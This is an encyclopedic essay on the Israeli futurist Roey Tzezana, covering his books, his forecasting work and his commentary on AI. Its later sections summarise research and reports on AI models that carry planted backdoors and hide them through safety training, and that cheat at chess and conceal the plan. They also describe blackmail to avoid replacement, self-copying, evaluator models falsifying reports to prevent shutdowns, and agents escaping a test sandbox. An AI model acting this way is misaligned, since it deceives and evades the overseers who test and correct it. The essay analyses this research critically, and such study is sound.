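# Roey Tzezana on artificial intelligence and technological risk

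## Tzezana's career, books and public role in Israel

Roey Tzezana (רועי צזנה) is an Israeli futurist at Tel Aviv University who explains new technology to Hebrew speakers in books, columns and lectures. He is known for arguing that in the coming decades people should fear whoever controls artificial intelligence more than the machines themselves. More recently, he has become known for forecasting that AI will send high-tech workers into manual trades. English readers mostly know him from the machine-translated edition of Hayadan, an Israeli popular-science site, where his surname appears as Tsezana, Tsezna or Cezana.

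His field is futures studies, the systematic study of possible and probable futures, usually through scenarios, expert surveys and trend analysis. A scenario is a reasoned description of one way the future could go, and its writer need not believe it will happen. A wild card is an event that forecasters judge unlikely but that would have a large effect. Tzezana lists wild cards, which he also calls "black swans", among his interests in a self-description from 2020, Live Forever Club's *Roey Tzezana*. A futurist who describes an attack with some new technology has not forecast one, so it would be unfair to count the scenario as a failed prediction when no attack comes. But because a scenario can hardly turn out wrong, Tzezana should be judged as a forecaster only on the occasions when he commits himself to a date, a number or a direction.

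Understanding his writing on AI requires a few more terms. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that does every intellectual task better than humans. Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using a technology for bad ends. People can already misuse language models, so a warning about misuse does not depend on a forecast of whether or when AGI or ASI will arrive.

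### From nanotechnology to forecasting

Tzezana earned a BSc in biology in 2005 and a PhD in nanotechnology in 2011, both at the Technion, the institute of technology in Haifa, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, a profile that dates from soon after his first book. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Roey Tzezana* adds a master's degree in nanotechnology. Neither profile lists a degree in computer science or economics. Futures studies draws people from many fields, so this does not disqualify him, but some descriptions of him as a computer expert suggest training that neither profile lists.

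He also graduated from Singularity University in California. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it to teach about fast-moving technologies. Diamandis had earlier founded the XPRIZE Foundation, where Tzezana later worked. The connection places him in an international circle that expects technology to advance very quickly and, on the whole, to do good.

Tzezana's first known post at Tel Aviv University was a fellowship at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, listed in both early profiles. At about the same time he was chief scientist of Tela Labs, which the Lifeboat Foundation describes as labs for public and social innovation and entrepreneurship. Later profiles list him at the university's Blavatnik Center, which does interdisciplinary cyber research. No profile gives the year of the move, but he already had the Blavatnik affiliation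 when he gave a public talk after his second book came out in 2017.

The dates of his work outside the university are just as loose. XPRIZE runs large public competitions with prizes in the tens of millions of dollars, and Tzezana led its research on human longevity, as his author page at the longevity organisation Lifespan.io, *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*, records. The Live Forever Club page already linked him to XPRIZE in September 2020. By the time of a later profile, Jio Institute's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, from a university in India, the XPRIZE job lay in the past. So did a post as Head of Methodologies at SparkBeyond, an AI start-up that does strategic analysis and forecasting. The same profile gives his current work as building autonomous forecasting systems and using generative AI to simulate geopolitical scenarios. One example is [a war game that he and colleagues ran with a simulated Hassan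 Nasrallah](), the Hezbollah leader, which

 Hayadan's *Future research* summarises.

Tzezana co-founded SimPolitix, a political forecasting project, and TeleBuddy, a firm that operates telepresence robots, through which he has taught and lectured remotely on other continents. His newest role is at the SHIELD.ai Institute, an AI safety institute. Avi Blizovsky (בליזובסקי, 2026) introduces him as its co-founder and chief research director in *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* ("When artificial intelligence learns to get round the rules").

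Researchers at Tel Aviv University also led the work on Israel's national AI strategy of 2020. Tzezana's post at the university is not evidence that he took part, and none of his profiles lists a role in that work. This includes the Jio Institute profile, which mentions generative AI and so almost certainly postdates the strategy.

### The two books

*The Guide to the Future* (המדריך לעתיד) came out in late 2013. Its Hebrew subtitle, listed in VIAF's library record *Tzezana, Roey*, translates as "the technological revolutions that will change our lives". Tzezana crowdfunded the book, and the Lifeboat Foundation reports that it became a bestseller, went through three editions and was being translated into other languages. The library record and the profiles contain no outline of its chapters or argument, and no publisher's name for either book.

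Tzezana's second book, *Rulers of the Future* (השולטים בעתיד), appeared in Hebrew in Tel Aviv in 2017 and drew a critical review from the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld. Its English subtitle is "Leviathans, sharks and the hope for change". The blunter Hebrew subtitle opens with *hon-shilton*, "capital-government", a common Israeli phrase for the entanglement of big money with political power.

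Van Creveld retells Tzezana's argument in his review, *From Bad to Worse, I Myself Would Say*. Sensors are now so small and cheap that somebody can record nearly everything, in streets, homes and even bodies. Storage keeps the recordings permanently, and AI finds patterns in them. Tzezana argues that this benefits states and the business titans who produce the technology. He calls the states leviathans, after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book. Rulers have always wanted to know about their subjects, and better information makes rebellion easier to prevent. He calls the business titans sharks. They lack a state's legal powers but can use what they know about people to influence what those people want. Tzezana's main fear is that the two groups will cooperate even more closely than they already do and reduce everyone else to a kind of servitude. Van Creveld illustrates the danger with China's Social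 Credit System, as the press described it in 2017, though his review leaves it unclear whether the example is his own or the book's.

Tzezana's remedy is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a body that runs on shared rules, usually in software, without a head office. It would gather as much information about its members as a surveillance state does and process it in similar ways, but every member could see both the data and the rules for using it. In return, members would provide one another with services such as insurance and dispute resolution, faster and more cheaply than existing institutions do. Tzezana hopes this would keep both leviathans and sharks in check and preserve democracy.

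Van Creveld thinks, as his title indicates, that an organisation in which everyone publicly rates everyone else on everything, all the time, would be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Who is right depends on where the harm of surveillance comes from. Opening the files does help if the harm comes from secrecy, where a ruler knows all about the subjects and they know nothing of the ruler. But if being watched is itself the harm, the scheme only adds neighbours and colleagues to the watchers. Nothing in the proposal, as van Creveld reports it, would stop a government from continuing its own collection, or from joining the organisation and reading the open data along with everyone else. The book may have an answer that his short, hostile review leaves out.

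In his talks on AI, Tzezana returned to the book's question about who profits. Hayadan's *The fear is not about artificial intelligence* reports that he told an audience at the Bloomfield Science Museum in Jerusalem to worry about the people who control AI and what they could do with it.

Tzezana's author page at Lifespan.io quotes an Israeli finance minister calling one of his books "a book that every politician should read". The page names neither the minister nor the book, so the praise is hard to assess. It also credits him with "several" bestsellers, while the Jio Institute names two books.

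### Columns, classrooms and conference halls

For years his public work centred on Mada Acher (מדע אחר, roughly "a different science"), a blog for which he was the main writer and editor. He also wrote a column for the Technion's magazine. He ran a course called "Breakthrough Technologies" at the Hebrew University and directed other courses about the future at the Technion and for private organisations. He gave a TEDx talk and keeps a YouTube channel. By his own account, he has appeared often on television and radio and spoken to hundreds of conference audiences.

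The Hayadan columns are the part of Tzezana's work in Israel that a reader without Hebrew can follow. Hayadan's *futurology* page lists 24 pieces under his name between late January 2023 and early May 2024, 17 of them in the last four months, about one a week. In most, he starts from a single new finding or event, such as petunias that glow, an American farmer who illegally cloned a giant sheep, or a boy who heard for the first time after two drops of a treatment in his ear, and considers what could come of it. About nine deal with AI or autonomous machines. He wrote about programmers who feared for their jobs after ChatGPT, employers who use AI to interview and monitor staff, and robots fighting robots in Ukraine.

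Some of these columns are more sceptical than his reputation as an enthusiast suggests. In January 2023 he wrote that driverless taxis had reached a few cities but were nowhere near replacing drivers, and that privately owned autonomous cars were even further off, and he asked what had gone wrong. A year later he discussed an experiment in which researchers had trained an AI to behave maliciously, calling the basic result unsurprising before turning to the details. His enthusiasm also shows on his author page, Hayadan's *Comprehensive coverage*, where he reports with excitement on a draft of Kurzweil's next book about the singularity, which he heard presented at a futurists' conference, and describes showing schoolchildren how to write books with AI.

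According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Tzezana has carried out studies with or for bodies including government ministries, the Israeli police and the European Union. In his own profile, he lists education, work, biotechnology, crime and warfare as the subjects he cares about most. Neither profile includes titles for these studies, and the list of clients is not evidence that any ministry acted on what he wrote.

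In 2026 Tzezana spoke largely to business audiences. In July, on a podcast of the Israeli business daily Globes, he talked with Hila Weisberg (ויסברג, 2026), in *בחסות ה-AI הייטקיסטים יבינו שאין להם ברירה וילכו לצווארון הכחול*, about his forecast that high-tech workers would have no choice but to take blue-collar work. On 12 October he spoke in Tel Aviv to the Silicon Club, a forum of Israeli high-tech chief executives, about the dangers of autonomous AI systems. On 1 December he repeated his forecast about high-tech workers at the Globes Israel Business Conference, as Nevo Shapir (שפיר, 2026) reports in *הייטקיסט יהיה אינסטלטור?* ("Will the techie be a plumber?").

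Blizovsky's account of that evening shows how Tzezana engages an audience. He opened with desert kites, the huge stone hunting traps that people built across the Middle East thousands of years ago. Their walls began low, so the animals suspected nothing, and then closed in until there was no way out. He suggested that progress in AI could be similar, with each improvement limited and useful on its own. An earlier talk in the United States had a very different tone. Jewish Rhody's *the future is about to get better* promised readers data showing that humanity's situation improves decade after decade, and a benevolent future ahead. The two views are compatible, since general progress can coexist with one very dangerous technology, but someone who heard only one of the talks would miss part of what he thinks.

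### Commercial interests

The Jewish Rhody announcement also lists eBay, Intel, Microsoft and SanDisk among the companies for which Tzezana has lectured or consulted. This work, along with his involvement in SparkBeyond, SimPolitix and TeleBuddy, is relevant to how readers interpret his enthusiasm. When he tells an audience that AI can forecast events or simulate leaders, he is describing the kind of product he has helped to build. He has practical knowledge that most commentators lack, but also a reason to think well of the method.

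Tzezana's professional interests can be hard to spot in a single column. In December 2023 Hayadan published his article on a new competition to stop ageing, with $101 million in prizes. The sum and date match XPRIZE Healthspan, a contest run by the foundation whose longevity research he had led. His position at the SHIELD.ai Institute gives him an opposing interest in stressing AI's dangers, since an AI safety institute has more to do when business leaders take them seriously. His warnings about AI agents therefore need the same outside checking as his praise for AI forecasting.

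## His scenario studies and simulations of misuse and conflict

Tzezana's most formal research on misuse dates from before ChatGPT. In 2016 and 2017 he published two journal articles on how criminals and terrorists might exploit the internet of things, meaning ordinary objects, from door locks to hospital pumps, that contain sensors and connect to a network. *Crime and IoT*, a Tel Aviv University project description, gives the reasoning behind such work. Individual criminals end up with tools that looked like science fiction a few years earlier, so it is useful to think about new forms of burglary, fraud and identity theft before anyone can carry them out.

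### Expert scenarios for the internet of things

Tzezana's *Scenarios for crime and terrorist attacks using the internet of things* (2016) is a qualitative study. For *High-probability and wild-card scenarios for future crimes and terror attacks* (2017), he recruited 50 experts through Wikistrat, a consultancy that crowdsources analysis of political and security questions.

Tzezana used general morphological analysis, in which an analyst splits a problem into a few components and lists the options for each. Each combination of one option from every list is a candidate scenario. Tzezana's components were methods, motives and targets. If each list had ten options, for example, there would be 1,000 candidates, far more than a group would think of unprompted, and many would be strange. Practitioners normally discard the combinations that make no sense and examine the rest closely. Tzezana's experts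 suggested the components, ranked them by importance and developed the scenarios together.

Strange pairings are useful because people who try to imagine a terrorist attack tend to think of the last one they heard about. A table of combinations makes them consider motives and targets that do not usually go together, and Tzezana credits these pairings with producing his wild cards.

Among the high-impact scenarios, the likely ones included attacks on power plants, cyber wallets and personal assistants. The wild cards included terrorism by environmentalist groups, immature pranksters accidentally causing a disaster, and a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spreading through a critical but badly secured place such as a hospital.

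In May 2017, the year of the article, the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England's National Health Service. It spread mainly through ordinary Windows computers, so it only partly matches the study's hospital worm scenario, which was about connected objects. The study had identified the right weakness but classed the scenario as "unlikely". Anyone who credits the method with imagining the event should also count the ranking against it, although one case cannot show that the ranking was bad, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Showing that would require many scenarios, each with a probability and a deadline. Tzezana gives no date for his conclusion that the internet of things would have a dramatic role in crime and terrorism "in the near future".

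"High probability" in this study therefore means that a group of experts judged something likely. It is not a measured frequency, and because the experts worked together, their judgments can't be counted as 50 independent opinions. Tzezana declares that he was a senior analyst in Wikistrat's community, and he thanks its executives for helping to design the method and manage the participants. This arrangement is disclosed and fairly ordinary, but it means the company helped shape a study that also advertised its platform.

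A matrix also covers only the attackers that someone thought to put in it. In September 2024 pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies the next day, in an Israeli operation against Hezbollah (Fortune, 2024). Although pagers are not really part of the internet of things, the operation turned a small everyday device against the person carrying it, which is close to Tzezana's subject. But the attacker was a state, and state attackers fall outside a study framed around crime and terrorism. Days later Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, whom Tzezana and his colleagues chose to simulate.

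### The simulated Nasrallah and Khamenei

Intelligence officials needed some persuading about the Nasrallah war game, according to a summary in Hayadan's *digital duplicates*. Tzezana's accompanying illustration shows Nasrallah with a virtual Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, and their advisers. The summary compares the game to a Chinese decision a few years earlier to hold war games with virtual duplicates of real officers.

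The comparison is a little too favorable to the Nasrallah game. An army that duplicates its own officers can test a duplicate by giving the real officer the same problem and comparing their choices, which nobody could do with Nasrallah.

Games of this kind usually work in rounds. The designers give a language model a description of the leader, his aims, his past statements and the state of the crisis, and ask what he does next. They pass the answer to the models playing the other characters, and the next round begins. Repeating the whole game takes almost no effort, a great advantage for Tzezana, who once had to organise 50 experts. But every repeat draws on the same model. If a simulated Nasrallah fires rockets in 80 runs out of 100, the 80% describes how the model behaves under its instructions, not the chance that the real man would have fired.

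The simulated advisers are a weak point. When researchers had 2024 language models act out a team discussion before choosing a move, the discussion was shallow and unrealistically harmonious. The models also failed to reproduce differences between human players. Describing a player as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the outcome. This failure would make a simulation of Khamenei nearly useless, since the only reason to model a named man and his circle is that their characters and quarrels affect what they do. Tzezana's team may have found ways around the problem, but a convincing conversation would not show that they had, because language models are best at producing fluent speech.

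Newer models play more forcefully. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The players used nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. Human leaders have gone through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, although the games may have been harsher than those crises. Claude did best, winning 67% of the time.

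In simulations at King's College London, GPT was usually passive, and its opponents learned that they could escalate further than it would. When the researchers imposed a deadline, GPT launched a sudden, devastating nuclear attack, shortly after Gemini had confidently predicted more passivity. Anyone simulating a particular leader, such as Nasrallah, therefore needs to check whether the virtual leader still holds back or lashes out under a different deadline and with a different company's model. Otherwise, they may mistake the software's behavior for the leader's.

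Ynetnews' *The Ayatollah's shadow* reports on a simulation of a group rather than individuals. The Israeli company Askit simulated 122 commanders of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and asked who should succeed Khamenei. The simulated commanders showed almost no support for the traditional clerical path. The project is based on the idea that groups are easier to predict than single people because they fall into patterns. If that is right, Tzezana and his colleagues chose the harder problem. Askit's result is also hard to check, because nobody can poll the real commanders, and the person they prefer may not get the job.

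US intelligence agencies have also taken an interest in these tools. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the agencies, on how people and conversational AI can work together. Including people in the game has an advantage over simulating every participant, because someone who has studied the real leader can object when the virtual one does something the real one never would.

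Researchers could still test the simulated leaders against the recorded decisions of the real ones, although Nasrallah is dead and an Israeli strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026. But a model trained after the events may appear to predict them because its training data included what happened. A fair test would use questions about events later than the model's training data and give the model only the information that was public at each moment.

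Even then the model would lack the most important information. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Israeli intelligence spent much of the year before the strike monitoring the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers, which were held in both secure and less secure settings. Language models learn mainly from published text, and little was published about these meetings. A simulation can usefully suggest a move that analysts had not considered, but they cannot use it to judge how likely the move is.

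### AI persuasion on Reddit

*Deadly Persuasion*, Tzezana's column on the Hayadan site, starts from firmer evidence, an experiment on real people. The column can be attributed to him because its writer recalls a warning from his own book eight years earlier. That book is *Rulers of the Future*, so the column dates from 2025.

The experiment took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Users who change their minds award the successful commenter a "delta". Researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI bots on the forum without telling its users or moderators. The bots invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a surrogate mother.

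Tzezana reports that an average commenter succeeds about 3% of the time. Simple bots reached 17%, and bots that first searched a user's earlier posts for age, sex and political views reached 18%. He concludes that the AI was six times as persuasive as people. That follows from his figures, but Live Science, describing the researchers' draft, puts the advantage at three to six times. Three times would mean a success rate of about 9%, which is still striking but half the rate he reported. Reddit's lawyers threatened the university with legal action over the experiment, and the researchers had not published their results when he wrote.

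His political argument depends on a much smaller number. Some people had told him that AI persuasion would change little because the right and the left would each have bots, which would cancel each other out. He answers that governments have far more information about citizens than their opponents do, so those in power will have the more convincing AI. He cites the Reddit study as evidence that personal information helps AI persuade.

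Knowing about the reader helped the bots by one percentage point. The column counts 1,783 messages in all. Even if each sort of bot sent half of them, equally skilled bots would differ by a point or more by chance over half the time. The study therefore gives almost no support to the idea that a government's files would help it win arguments. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because a bot that knows nothing about its reader does nearly as well, and anybody can run one. That is alarming too, but it is a different danger from the one Tzezana describes. The experiment did not test his other reason, that persuasive AI needs computing power and money buys computing power.

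A delta shows only that someone who had asked to be persuaded said publicly, at that moment, that they had been. It doesn't show whether they still thought so a week later or would have voted differently. People scrolling past political posts, moreover, have not asked for an argument. The experiment did not involve an election, but Tzezana opens the column with the technology critic Tristan Harris's 2023 prediction that 2024 would see the last human elections, and writes that this becomes more plausible by the day.

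His claim that the bots passed as human is better supported, with one qualification. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, the researchers write that forum users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 original accounts, either because it recognised them as AI or merely because they looked like suspicious new accounts.

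The Zurich researchers want platforms to build better detection and verification. Tzezana hopes for laws against bots that sway opinion, non-profit groups that hunt for them, lessons in schools, and state "firewalls" against bots from abroad. The firewalls fit poorly with the rest of the column, because Tzezana fears what governments will do with their citizens' data but would let them decide which foreign voices are genuine.

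### Microsoft's test of protein screening

Another piece in Hayadan's futurology section has a headline about Microsoft developing 75,000 new toxins with AI to fight biological terrorism. Tzezana's authorship of this piece is unconfirmed.

The number is about right, but the headline makes it sound as if the "new toxins" were manufactured, when they existed only as text in computer files. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. Microsoft's researchers and their partners used openly available AI tools to rewrite known toxic proteins on a computer, then checked whether the screening software still caught them. A significant share got past. TMCnet's *AI Slips Past DNA Filters, Reveals “Zero-Day” in Biosecurity* counts more than 75,000 variants of 72 toxins. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives a compatible figure of more than 70,000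 and reports that nobody manufactured any of them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the aim was to test the screening, not to make anything more dangerous.

The summary under the headline more fairly describes the work as a controlled experiment that led the industry to update its filters, and the record supports this description. According to Microsoft, the researchers found the weakness in 2023 and reported it in *Science* in October 2025. TMCnet reports that about 3% of the highest-risk sequences still got through after the patches.

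The 3% is a proper measurement because the experiment had a known right answer, which was that the software should have flagged the order. Neither the expert panel nor the Nasrallah game could produce a measurement of this kind. However, the 3% is a rate per dangerous order. Estimating the risk of an attack would also require knowing how many people would place such an order and how many of them could do harm with what they received, and the experiment measured neither.

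## Who controls AI, and whether AI can escape control

Tzezana made his best-known claim about AI at Scientists' Night, an annual public science event, at the Bloomfield Science Museum. He told the audience that in the coming decades they need not fear AI slipping out of human control, but should fear the people who control it. The talk probably took place in autumn 2018. Hayadan reports that he cited an estimate that AI would make the world economy 16% larger by 2030, a figure the McKinsey Global Institute published in September 2018.

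Tzezana acknowledged how capable AI could be, describing how a program that had played a million games of Go against itself beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 with strategies that people had never thought of. But he also described a walking robot that loses a leg, or just a screw, and can no longer use anything it has learned about moving, whereas an injured person would limp or pick up a stick. It is hard to imagine machines taking over the world if they excel in familiar conditions but fail outside them. This may be why he thought an AI with its own desires was about 50 years away.

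Tzezana thought a race between countries was much closer. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, added that the most powerful cyberattacks could paralyse entire countries, and concluded that whoever controls the most sophisticated AI will in effect rule.

The argument assumes that an AI powerful enough to give someone control of the world will obey its owner, but Tzezana had put off the question of whether it would. He also tied the danger to machines acquiring desires. A September 2026 commentary in the Israeli news site Zman Yisrael describes a danger that doesn't require desires, in which systems deceive their developers and resist being switched off simply to finish the task they were given. If that is possible, the absence of machine desires does not mean the danger is 50 years away.

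### An agent with two masters

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Tzezana gave Israel Hayom a fuller account of what a controller could do, describing what he called the agent dilemma. An agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, acts for a client, who always has to wonder whose interests come first. He argued that an AI assistant may serve its maker before its user. It seems like the perfect agent because it has no will of its own, but a company developed it and keeps paying for it in order to make money.

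A company can deliberately build bias into an AI, but Tzezana thought unintended bias might be more serious, because AI learns from the past and carries old patterns forward. His example was software that advises American judges on whether a defendant will reoffend and rates Black defendants as higher risk. He said that people could call this racism, but that the rating is based on historical patterns, and that society should ask how to use this knowledge to rehabilitate people.

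That understates the problem with the data. Police and courts record arrests and convictions, which are not the same as crimes. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have longer records for the same conduct. The software will then be wrong about some of them, and better rehabilitation will not correct those errors.

Tzezana later applied the same suspicion to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In a column listed in Hayadan's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, he asks whether Grok seeks objective truth or extends Musk's influence. Users had noticed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering contested questions. xAI said that nobody had instructed the model to do this, and that it searched for its maker's opinion because it "knew" who its maker was. So the case fits the agent dilemma very well but fits his two kinds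 of bias rather badly, since the bias served the owner without being planned by him.

States worried Tzezana more than companies did. He told Israel Hayom that with AI, the Stasi or the KGB could have got into everybody's smartphone and monitored conversations for dissent. He described phones that restrict the sharing of a photograph because the government dislikes where someone took it, and said something similar already happened in certain unnamed countries. He wanted extremely tight "governmental, public, and legal" supervision if the state decides which values AI applies.

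The first of these is odd, because a government that abuses AI would be supervising itself, unless he meant an independent regulator. Courts and voters can restrain a democracy but can do very little about the totalitarian rulers he mentioned in the same answer, for whom he offered no remedy.

He also repeated his advice to worry about who controls AI instead of AI itself. He changed his reassurance slightly, since in 2018 it had covered the coming decades and now he said there was "currently" no reason to worry.

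### His dates for AGI and superintelligence

Tzezana was clearly thrilled by the prospect of artificial superintelligence. He thinks people invent more slowly because they specialise in one field, struggle to share what they know, become less open to new ideas as they age, and then die. In his view, a superintelligence would be like a thousand Einsteins, and not only in physics. The conversation then turned to who would own such a system, but didn't cover whether the owner could direct it.

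Asked when ASI would arrive, Tzezana said that Kurzweil expected AGI by about 2045 and that he agreed. But Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for 2029, and 2045 is his date for the singularity, when he expects people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence enormously. Tzezana may have confused the two dates, or he may have said AGI when he meant ASI, since the question was about ASI. His own forecast is therefore unclear.

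He also cited surveys, without naming them, in which Asian researchers expected ASI within 25 years and Western researchers expected it around 2060. In the best-known survey of the period, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, Asian respondents expected human-level AI in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. If he had that survey in mind, he placed the Western forecast far too early.

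Tzezana also said that GPT-3 was arguably already AGI, at least for text. He had a point, since a model that can discuss law, cookery and code is general in a way that a Go program is not. But in the same answer he described AGI as able to learn any subject a person can, carry knowledge between fields and draw conclusions from all of it, which GPT-3 could not do even in writing. Earlier in the interview he had called its text abilities limited. He also gave a date of 2045 without explaining what was still missing if AGI had already arrived for text, so the remark is probably best read as enthusiasm.

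His shorter-range expectations have been more accurate. He relayed a guess that GPT-4 would handle pictures, video and music, and two months later GPT-4 could take in pictures, but not video or music. In January 2024 he repeated predictions that within a decade AI would write complete programs as well as a full-time developer and produce most new code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, although engineers still directed much of the work.

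Tzezana's date of 2045 for AGI looks late. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned that the next breakthrough might be two years away and could produce a model that evades human control entirely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic was describing a possibility rather than the outcome it thinks most likely, and AI companies have reasons to see their own products as very important. Still, although enthusiasts like Tzezana usually expect advances too early, if his date is wrong, it is probably too late.

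### How he and Hayadan read the safety tests

On 24 January 2024 Tzezana discussed an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained language models to help the user when the year appeared to be 2023 and to do harm when it appeared to be 2024. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, which did not remove the hidden behaviour and in some cases only made the models look safer.

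His Hayadan column, *When the artificial intelligence is poisoned against the users*, retells this fairly and makes clear throughout that the researchers planted the fault themselves. He overstates the result once, when he writes that nobody has a real way to tell whether a model was poisoned early on. The researchers had shown the narrower result that the usual training failed to remove the fault.

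Tzezana turns an experiment about whether people can correct an AI into another argument about who owns it. He begins with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who feared that hackers could plant text on the web to corrupt future models, and he imagines intelligence agencies with a back door into the AI that writes everybody's code. The study addressed that danger, but it also addressed one that doesn't require a hacker. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, said in a passage quoted by IBTimes UK that if AI systems became deceptive, current techniques might struggle to remove the deception, and a model could become deceptive through ordinary training. In Tzezana's column, someone is always to blame. He even calls ordinary chatbots sleeper agents of a kind for the companies that make them, which is the agent dilemma again.

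He predicted that companies would find ways to deal with the problem, because that is how technology advances. Three months later Anthropic researchers showed that a fairly simple check of a model's internal activity could detect the planted behaviour, at least in models like those they had built. But in October 2025 Anthropic and its British partners found that planting a simple trigger was easier than people had thought, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough in every size of model they tried.

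Hayadan has since published several more pieces on tests of this kind. Tzezana illustrated most of them, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote them, so they are better evidence of what his readers were seeing than of what he thinks.

Hayadan's *When artificial intelligence cheats at all costs* describes hundreds of chess games that Palisade Research, a safety research group, set up between an OpenAI model and a far stronger chess program. The model turned to cheating in about a third of the games and won that way in about 6%. The writer reports both figures, but only after an opening that makes it sound as if ChatGPT had simply triumphed. The piece also covers OpenAI research from March 2025, in which penalising a model for signs that it planned to cheat removed the signs but not the cheating. The writer advises companies to treat AI with respect and suspicion, to appoint managers who use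 carefully chosen AIs to supervise the others, and to expect that some AI will eventually rebel against the organisation that "employs" it.

Judging by its summary, Hayadan covered Claude Opus 4 less carefully in 2025. The summary describes a model that seeks to survive, sends extortion letters, tries to copy itself and even develops worms. Every item has some basis in the safety tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned and described in its *System Card* (2025). But the blackmail happened in a fictional scenario, and Fortune (2025) explains that the testers had left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. The worms came from an early version that Apollo Research, an outside group, had examined. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's reply that the finished model behaved roughly like others on the market, although the company admitted it had not repeated Apollo's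 tests on the finished model.

These omissions are serious, but the result is still informative. The model could either accept replacement or resort to blackmail, and according to PC Gamer it chose blackmail in 84% of runs.

In the spring of 2026, Dawn Song of Berkeley and her colleagues reported that models assigned to assess other models sometimes falsified the results, or interfered, to keep the others from being shut down. Song told Fortune (2026) that the instructions had not mentioned protecting anyone. Hayadan's summary reports this accurately, but its headline about a brotherhood of machines attributes a motive to the models, and the researchers had recorded only behaviour. A model trained on human writing might reproduce a story about loyalty without being loyal. Whatever the cause, the finding is a problem for the advice to let some AIs supervise others, because the supervisors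 may falsify their reports.

The last of these pieces concerns *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report of 4 June 2026 on AI that helps to develop its own successors. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Hayadan's headline goes further, saying that Anthropic wants to hit the brakes. Anthropic added that a worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead.

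A pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to know that the others had stopped. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Anthropic wrote. Futurism quotes this and points out that a pause would also suit Anthropic, which had just become the most valuable AI company in the world and would keep its lead. The criticism is fair, but a company can profit from a proposal that is also right, and verification would be equally difficult whichever laboratory raised the problem.

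This report makes Tzezana's old distinction harder to maintain. According to Anthropic, whether people can keep control of AI depends on whether anybody can control the companies and governments racing to build it.

### Too late to worry

In a comment on Hayadan's report of the Jerusalem talk, a reader agreed that AI would not take over in the next few decades but argued that if people did not start worrying now, it would be too late. The reader claimed that once an intelligence surpasses humans in every field, nobody will be able to control it, and the end of humanity is certain.

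The certainty is unjustified, because a more capable system need not be hostile or even uncontrollable. The point about timing is much stronger. Tzezana trusts companies to find a fix through trial and error, which works as long as people notice the errors and survive them. His January 2024 column gives a reason for doubt, because some of the safety training it describes hid the fault. A company that checked only whether its model looked safe would have concluded that the repair had worked.

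Tzezana has a good reply, although he does not seem to have made it in these words. Nobody can repair a machine that does not exist yet, so work on superintelligence in 2018 might have been wasted, while surveillance and biased software were already harming people. Since every AI has an owner, laws that hold owners responsible for what their systems do would help against both dangers.

Both sides could find support in the events of 2026. In July, according to PBS, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an environment for testing their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers about models that had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some by breaking into other companies' networks.

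The agents acted against their operators' wishes outside the laboratory, eight years into the decades for which Tzezana had told people not to worry. Full loss of control also requires that the operators cannot correct the system, and none of the companies is known to have been unable to stop its models. The agents did not need desires to do so. Justin Cappos, a professor at NYU Tandon, explains the OpenAI case by saying that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless explicitly trained not to. So the reader was right to want an early start. In Tzezana's favour, the failures came while people could still learn from them, and in each case a company had chosen the test and built the inadequate barrier.

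Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further and tells PBS that machines going rogue is the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Tzezana's 2018 talk had much the same emphasis. A University of Zurich survey of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States offers some evidence that one worry does not crowd out the other. Respondents feared AI's present harms more than a future catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe did not make them care less about the present harms.

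Cappos also says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who feared losing control if they pressed ahead and falling behind if they didn't, and so wanted governments and other outsiders to restrain everyone at once.

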